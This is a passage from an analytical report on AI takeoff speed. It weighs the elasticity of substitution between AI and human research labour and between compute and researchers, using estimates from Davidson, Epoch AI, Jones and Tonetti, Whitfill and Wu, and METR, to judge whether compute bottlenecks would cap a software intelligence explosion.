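| *GATE*, strictest setting | −5 | 0.17 | 2.3 times |

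All four preferred values imply stronger bottlenecks than Davidson's, although GATE's default is only slightly stricter. Only the top of GATE's range implies weaker ones. Benjamin Jones also tries Davidson's value, −0.5, as an alternative. Davidson is therefore at the optimistic end of this group. The difference matters because, with half the tasks automated, his ceiling is about three times as high as Jones and Tonetti's.

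### How far this reaches Davidson's result

Jones and Tonetti forecast income, whereas takeoff time concerns only what AI could do. A forecast of 2.5% growth in 2075 therefore doesn't translate into a takeoff time.

Jones and Tonetti's elasticity is still relevant because they apply it to research as well as to goods. In the earlier toy calculation, crossing the effective FLOP gap takes one second without automation and a quarter of a second with Davidson's ρ. With Jones and Tonetti's ρ of −2.33, it takes 0.41 seconds, which is about two thirds longer than with Davidson's value but less than half the time without automation.

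A proper test would set ρ to −1 or −2.33 in the Full Takeoff Model and change nothing else. Jones and Tonetti, Benjamin Jones, and Epoch AI each built their own model instead. The run described earlier that lowered ρ in research to −1.25 also changed the FLOP gap and the trade-off with thinking time, so it can't isolate the effect of substitution.

The models also differ in how fast automation happens. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the disagreement between the two groups largely to weak links. *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to a talk by Charles Jones, puts more weight on timing. In the fastest scenario it discusses, growth reaches 13% by 2040, but the reply predicts at least 30% on the grounds that automation will come sooner.

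Jones and Tonetti's results support the point about timing. The two versions of their model have the same elasticity, yet growth in 2040 is a little over 2% in one and nearly 10% in the other. The difference comes from how fast machines improve, which makes the initial automation rate 1.7% a year in the first and about 4% in the second.

The elasticity matters in their model too. They summarise the strength of the feedback between automation and research in a single number, Φ, and growth eventually explodes if Φ is above 1. It is approximately

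Φ = (h + x/(1 − σ))/g

where h is the rate at which people improve at their tasks (0.5% a year), x is the initial automation rate and g is initial growth in total output (3%). With σ at 0.3, Φ is about 1 at the slower automation rate and 2.1 at the faster one. Putting Davidson's 0.67 into the formula at the slower rate gives 1.9. Within the range of automation rates that Jones and Tonetti consider, then, a critic can reasonably say that substitution matters about as much as speed.

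Davidson's automation rate is far outside that range. He and Epoch AI tie automation to effective compute, whereas Jones and Tonetti start from how quickly firms have automated work in the past. (Benjamin Jones lets the reader choose how many tasks AI does, so his model has no timetable.) At a constant 4% a year, going from 20% of tasks automated to 90% would take about 52 years, and at 1.7% about 122 years.

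These figures are only roughly comparable. Automation speeds up over time in Jones and Tonetti's model, and they count physical tasks and actual adoption, which should make automation slower than growth in what AI could do. But Davidson's best-guess run takes only about 12 years even when AI does none of the research or production. No elasticity of substitution between AI and human work affects that figure, so these elasticities can't explain the difference between 12 years and half a century. Most of the difference comes from whether one predicts AI's abilities from growth in computing power or from the history of automation.

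## Whether computing power limits AI research

Even AI that can do every research task needs computing power to test its ideas. The two sides disagree most about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms at an accelerating rate while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. Such an explosion could happen only if abundant AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips for experiments.

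### The case for a low ceiling

In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), researchers at Epoch AI argued that such an explosion is unlikely. Their earlier work suggested that it would be about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input, but research also needs data from experiments. Of the software fields they studied, AI had the fastest growth in computing power for experiments and the fastest progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. They take this as a sign that experiments matter, though it doesn't show how far extra researchers could replace experiments.

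Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of the elasticity of substitution for AI research, so it used Oberfield and Raval's (2014) estimate of 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing. According to Epoch AI, that is low enough for an intelligence explosion to fizzle out before software becomes ten times as efficient.

The post doesn't show the calculation. Davidson reconstructed it by rounding the elasticity to ρ = −0.4 and giving computing power and cognitive labour equal weight. Under the ceiling formula, software progress can then reach at most about 6 times its current pace, however many AI researchers there are. Software could still improve well over tenfold at that pace, so Epoch AI's conclusion also depends on ideas becoming harder to find.

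Davidson guessed the same sixfold limit in 2023 for GDP with a fixed capital stock, so he doesn't dispute a ρ of about −0.4 for the economy as a whole. The disagreement is over whether software research resembles the rest of the economy.

### Davidson's reply

Davidson responds in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a note for the research organisation Forethought. He says economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap software progress at between about 2 and 100 times today's pace. He gives seven reasons not to rely on these estimates for AI research.

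Four of the reasons concern the number:

- **Poor data.** Elasticities are hard to estimate in any industry, so the published values deserve limited weight.
- **Better workers.** The estimates cover firms that hire more people, whereas AI researchers would also become smarter and faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the company's best instead of its median.
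- **Cheaper experiments.** If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips.
- **Implausible ceilings.** Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. Abundant researchers could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of the software. A washing machine factory has far less to gain from such changes.

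The argument that more efficient algorithms allow more experiments is weaker if only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative, because more efficient algorithms don't increase the number of those. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from small experiments. He adds that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of AI chips, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down. This is good evidence against an elasticity near zero, but weaker evidence against an elasticity of 0.7, since the number of researchers grew over the same period.

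The other three reasons concern the use of a CES function at all. Long-run estimates of ρ tend to be closer to zero than short-run ones, perhaps because firms need time to invent methods that suit a new mix of inputs, and fast AI researchers might do this in days or weeks. Economists also estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, while an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Finally, CES treats the inputs as links in a chain, but there may be several routes to better AI, and researchers could take whichever needs the least computing power.

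Doubts about extrapolation make every forecast less certain, including Davidson's, but they don't show that substitution is easy. His preferred range for ρ, −0.2 to 0, comes mainly from his judgement about plausible ceilings. He used the same method in 2023, when he guessed a ceiling for hardware research from a thought experiment. He acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

The table shows how many times faster research would go if cognitive labour increased while computing power stayed fixed, again with equal weights.

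| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 (Epoch AI's example) | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 (bottom of Davidson's range) | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no limit |

Davidson argues that the choice of elasticity within his range matters little until labour has grown by a factor of about 100,000. This slightly understates the effect, since the choice already makes a threefold difference when labour has grown by a factor of 1,000. But he is right that the largest differences come late.

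Davidson concludes there is a 10–40% chance that AI will raise effective training compute by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware. That is well above what one would expect from the borrowed elasticities.

### The effect on takeoff time

Much of this dispute is about what happens after takeoff. In the earlier toy calculation, crossing the effective FLOP gap takes one second without automation and a quarter of a second with Davidson's best guess for substitution between tasks. If research also needs computing power, in fixed supply and with the same weight as cognitive work, the crossing takes 0.40 seconds with Cobb-Douglas, 0.44 seconds at ρ = −0.2 and 0.49 seconds at ρ = −0.4.

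Most of the slowdown therefore comes from giving computing power any weight at all, and moving from Davidson's range to Epoch AI's example adds much less. So takeoff time may depend more on whether software research needs computing power for experiments, and the *Takeoff speeds report* is inconsistent about this. The toy calculation also overstates the slowdown, because the supply of chips grows during takeoff in Davidson's simulation.

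### The argument from history

Another argument against a low elasticity is that the inputs have grown unevenly. Between 2012 and 2025, computing power for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude, while labour in frontier AI research grew by three or four. If the inputs were strong complements, labour should by now be the bottleneck and extra chips should be nearly useless.

Suppose computing power and labour mattered equally in 2012, and computing power has since grown 10,000-fold relative to labour. In a CES function with ρ = −0.4, another 1% of computing power would now add only about 0.02% to research input, compared with 0.5% under Cobb-Douglas. Yet AI researchers keep asking for more chips, and their employers keep buying them.

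One answer is that chips became much cheaper per operation while wages rose, so companies would have used more computing power per researcher at any elasticity above zero. The increase in computing power per researcher therefore helps estimate the elasticity only when compared with the change in relative prices. With an elasticity of 0.7, a 10,000-fold increase would require a roughly 500,000-fold change in relative prices.

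The sceptic can better answer that near-frontier experiments are the scarce input. Their number has probably stayed level or fallen, while effective research labour, adjusted for duplicated effort and lower average quality, may have grown about tenfold. In the table, tenfold growth in labour gives similar results at −0.4 and at 0, so data from the past decade can't rule out either value. Davidson accepted the historical argument against the simple version of the model but was less sure that it works against the version based on near-frontier experiments.

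The sceptic's case then depends on small experiments being a poor guide to large models, and there is some evidence that they are. A University of Chicago team, writing in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, reviewed past algorithmic advances, ran small tests of its own, and found that the largest advances took a lot of computing power to develop and validate. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) likewise estimate that algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale.

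Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected to have more chips each year. If the supply of chips had been fixed, they would have had more reason to look for algorithms that work at a constant scale.

### An estimate from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first direct estimate of the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labour in AI research. They used 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They compared computing power per employee with the price of labour relative to computing power. If companies shift strongly towards an input when it gets cheaper, the two inputs are good substitutes.

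With raw computing power as the model's input, the estimated elasticity was 2.58, which would mean that labour can readily replace computing power. When near-frontier experiments were the input instead, the estimate was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more experiments.

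The versions disagree because computing power became cheaper relative to wages while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. In both, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing power. A growing share suggests that an input is a substitute for labour if it is getting cheaper, and a complement if it is getting more expensive.

The data are weak for both estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research computing power over time, so they assumed that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training in every year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by construction, so the estimate of −0.10 depends entirely on whether headcount moved with relative prices after accounting for training compute. The assumed ratio also looks wrong, since a later estimate from Epoch AI suggests that 90% of OpenAI's research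 and development computing power in 2024 went to experiments. An error in the ratio's level alone would be harmless, but changes in the ratio over time would bias both results.

Most of the robustness checks give similar results. Using data only from DeepMind, the company with the best wage data, the estimated elasticities are 2.30 and −0.01. But when Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of computing power, the higher estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. That corresponds to a ρ of about −0.12, within Davidson's preferred range.

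The difference between the versions matters a great deal for whether an unlimited explosion is possible. With an elasticity above 1, Whitfill and Wu's model allows an explosion if the returns to research are high enough. Below 1, it allows an explosion only if each improvement makes the next so much easier that a constant number of human researchers could already produce one, a condition they consider fairly implausible. A large but temporary acceleration is still possible below 1 and would be enough to shorten takeoff.

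Later work hasn't replaced this estimate. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, concluded that the existing data were too weak to settle the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) models substitution between human and AI labour but leaves limits on experiments to future research.

Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which calls their earlier findings inconclusive. It proposes giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. Since that would be expensive, AI companies could use AI labour in the experiment, or ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both.

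Cunningham and colleagues also tried to measure the feedback loop without knowing the elasticity. They estimate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, raised research effort by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain while its models' scores rose 16 points, or about 9% a point. The engineers probably overestimated the gain, but the gain per point seems to be rising. A compute bottleneck would make it fall.

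### What current speed-ups can reveal

Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, examined the elasticity of substitution (σ) between coding and other research work, rather than between labour and computing power. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) asked how much more research they were getting done, assuming that they used to spend half their time coding and that AI helped only with code.

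If g is the speed-up per hour of coding, the total gain in a researcher's output is

U = (0.5·g^(σ − 1) + 0.5)^(1/(σ − 1))

and the increase in code is M = g^σ/U^(σ − 1). Setting M at 8 gives these results:

| σ | Implied speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 times |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
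| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

The gain barely depends on σ because two effects nearly cancel. When coding and other work are complements, extra code is worth less, but researchers also shift time from coding to other work. To produce eight times as much code in less time, they must code far more than eight times as fast. METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* illustrates the cancellation, which is almost exact when code output rises by a factor of e², or about 7.4.

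The elasticity still matters for forecasts. The cancellation requires an observed increase in code of about this size, and the gain from a given speed-up in coding depends heavily on σ.

Kwa also uses the figures to argue that σ is at least 0.5, since he thinks Anthropic's researchers are less than 23 times as fast at coding and spend more than 17% of their time on it. For this kind of work, that would rule out Demirer and colleagues' value of 0.25 and Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3. But AI may write longer code for the same purpose, and people may use AI for things that weren't worth doing before. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) show in *Formal Uplift* that time savings on such new tasks can greatly exaggerate the gain in value. One of Kwa's colleagues suspects that the real increase in code was closer to 2.5 times. In that case, an elasticity of 0.3 would imply only about a fivefold speed-up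 in coding, which is plausible.

Kwa converts researchers' output into overall progress using a Cobb-Douglas rule with a weight of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on computing power. A 2.83-fold increase in researchers' output then makes research 1.77 times as fast. Replacing Cobb-Douglas with ρ = −0.4 and keeping the weights gives 1.68. No existing measurement is precise enough to detect that difference, so we can't use present speed-ups to determine whether Davidson or Epoch AI is right about computing power.

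The same problem affects METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no bottleneck that would prevent more. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check this judgement. Even if it is correct, a doubling is well below a sixfold ceiling.

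In an interview published in late November 2026, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, also called recursive self-improvement a major factor in his company's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The term here covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. His remark is weak evidence on whether computing power limits AI research, because AI could be a major factor in progress whichever side is right about the elasticity of substitution.
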